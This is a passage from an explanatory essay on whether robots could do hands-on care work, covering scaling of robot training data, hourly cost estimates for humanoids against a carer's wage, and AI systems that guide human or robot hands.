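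Other groups report similar trends. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Robots Learn Skills from 20,854 Hours of Human Video* says that in Nvidia's EgoScale project, the error fell by a steady amount each time the data grew by a given factor, and that this error closely tracked performance on a real robot. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Jak wytresować robota. Potrzebuje miliona godzin nagrań*, Dyna Robotics trained versions of its model on 1,000 to a million hours of video with the same mix of sources, and performance on 39 robot tasks rose with the amount of video. On precise manufacturing tasks, the company says, the success rate rose from 20% to 80–90% although the task-specific data stayed the same.

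The gains can be large. Generalist tested three jobs: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. Models that had learned only the job itself succeeded 19% of the time on average. GEN-0 reached 64%, and GEN-1 reached 99% with about an hour of robot data for each job. According to ETV Bharat's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), Xiaomi's model averaged 75% success on four jobs with less than 10 hours of demonstrations per job, compared with 40% for π0.5. With up to about 40 hours, Xiaomi's model averaged 85%. But its success rate at refilling a printer fell from 70% to 60% with the extra demonstrations, which suggests that there were too few trials to trust small differences.

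Companies that sell robots or robot models produced nearly all of this evidence. Generalist announced in November 2025 that robotics was "no longer limited by data", while Dyna Robotics called data the field's greatest bottleneck nine months later. Each was promoting its own model. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, looked for scaling laws in 198 research papers, so the idea doesn't rest on company claims alone. But these trends come from jobs like packing phones, and nobody has published a scaling trend for tasks in which a robot has to feel how much of a person's weight it is supporting.

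### The price of a body

Rivière and Denain give prices for several robots, none of which can yet do a carer's job. The table spreads each price over three years so that it can be compared with wages. The three-year lifetime is assumed for illustration, and the figures exclude repair costs.

| Robot | Price | Per hour, at 2,000 hours a year | Per hour, at 20 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | $2.25 | $0.62 |
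| 1X Neo | $20,000 | $3.33 | $0.91 |
| Galaxea R1 Lite | $40,000 | $6.67 | $1.83 |
| Figure 03 | $130,000 | $21.67 | $5.94 |

Even the most expensive option costs less per hour than the carer, but a slow robot needs more hours to do the same work. A Figure 03 used 20 hours a day, with $12 an hour of computing, costs about $18 an hour. If it took five times as long as the carer, the work she does in an hour for $25 would cost about $90.

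Twenty hours a day may also be too optimistic. Rivière and Denain report that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery, while wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours. A humanoid has to use energy to hold itself up as well as to move. Carrying its own computer would shorten its running time further, because the 3.4 kilowatts needed for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would drain a two-kilowatt-hour battery in 35 minutes.

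Touch sensors wear out too, because they have to be on the surfaces that rub against things and soft enough to register a light contact. Skin repairs itself, but someone has to recalibrate or replace a worn sensor, because its readings differ from the ones the robot trained on. If a set of fingertips cost $500 and lasted 500 hours, it would add only $1 an hour, but the robot could hurt someone if nobody noticed that a fingertip was worn.

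The need to react quickly restricts a robot's design more than it raises the cost. A dropped cup falls about 1 cm in the first 50 milliseconds and 5 cm in the first 100. A robot that sent its touch readings to a distant data centre and waited for an answer could easily lose the cup, so the fastest reactions have to run on board. Figure's small balance network suggests that this can take little computing power.

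### Changing the job to suit the machine

An employer can avoid some of these costs by rearranging the work. Staples Canada replaced the conveyors in its largest warehouse with robots. At Narita Airport in Japan, self-driving wheelchairs that take passengers between floors are connected to the lifts, so they don't have to find and press a button.

Care homes already do something similar when they use a hoist. A motor lifts the woman in a sling, so nobody has to judge how hard to pull, and a robot might be able to do the rest of the job much sooner than it could lift her by hand. But the carer was trying to give the woman just enough help to stand up herself. The hoist moves her safely but does all the work, so she gets no practice at standing. Redesign often makes a task easier by dropping part of it, and the customer may have wanted that part.

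Machines can also use senses that people lack. Scales under the legs of a bed would show her weight shifting before she began to stand, and a depth camera could measure her sway in millimetres in the dark. Rivière and Denain describe a $29,000 drone that makes three-dimensional scans inside boilers and mine shafts, where a person might not be able to go. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do by vision alone, given enough demonstrations. But cameras are a poorer substitute for touch when what matters is out of sight, such as the pressure of a hand on a bruise under a nightdress.

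### Borrowing someone else's hands

A machine with no body can guide a person through a physical task. A nurse on a telephone advice line does this when she talks a daughter through lifting a parent, relying on the daughter's balance and sense of touch. An AI system could take the nurse's place without the sensors or motors a robot would need to do the lifting.

In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse described Robin, a set of language-model agents it used to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste. It suggested drugs to test, and human scientists did the experiments. Robin analysed their results, proposed a follow-up experiment to find which genes had become more active, and chose more drugs to test. Its final choice was ripasudil, which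 doctors already used for another eye disease. The drug made the cells clear more waste in the laboratory, but that doesn't show that it would help patients.

Robin did much of the intellectual work of a research project without a body, which is evidence against the strongest form of the body claim. That work also counts towards AGI under definitions that leave out physical tasks. But Robin still relied on the bodily skill of the scientists, who knew how to handle living cells without killing them and didn't have to put that knowledge into words for the system.

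This arrangement works best when the person can wait for directions. A scientist can wait an hour for the next instruction. But when a mother's knees give way, her daughter has half a second to react, which is less time than it takes to say "hold her under the arms", so whoever is doing the lifting must already have the fast skills.

An AI system can also direct a robot's hands. Anthropic tested general language models as supervisors of smaller networks trained to control robot arms. Even with the best supervisors, the combination usually did slightly worse than the smaller network alone, but the strongest language models did help on tasks that the network couldn't do by itself. Using a worker's hands avoids the need to build or train a robot, but the care home still has to pay $25 an hour for the worker's time.
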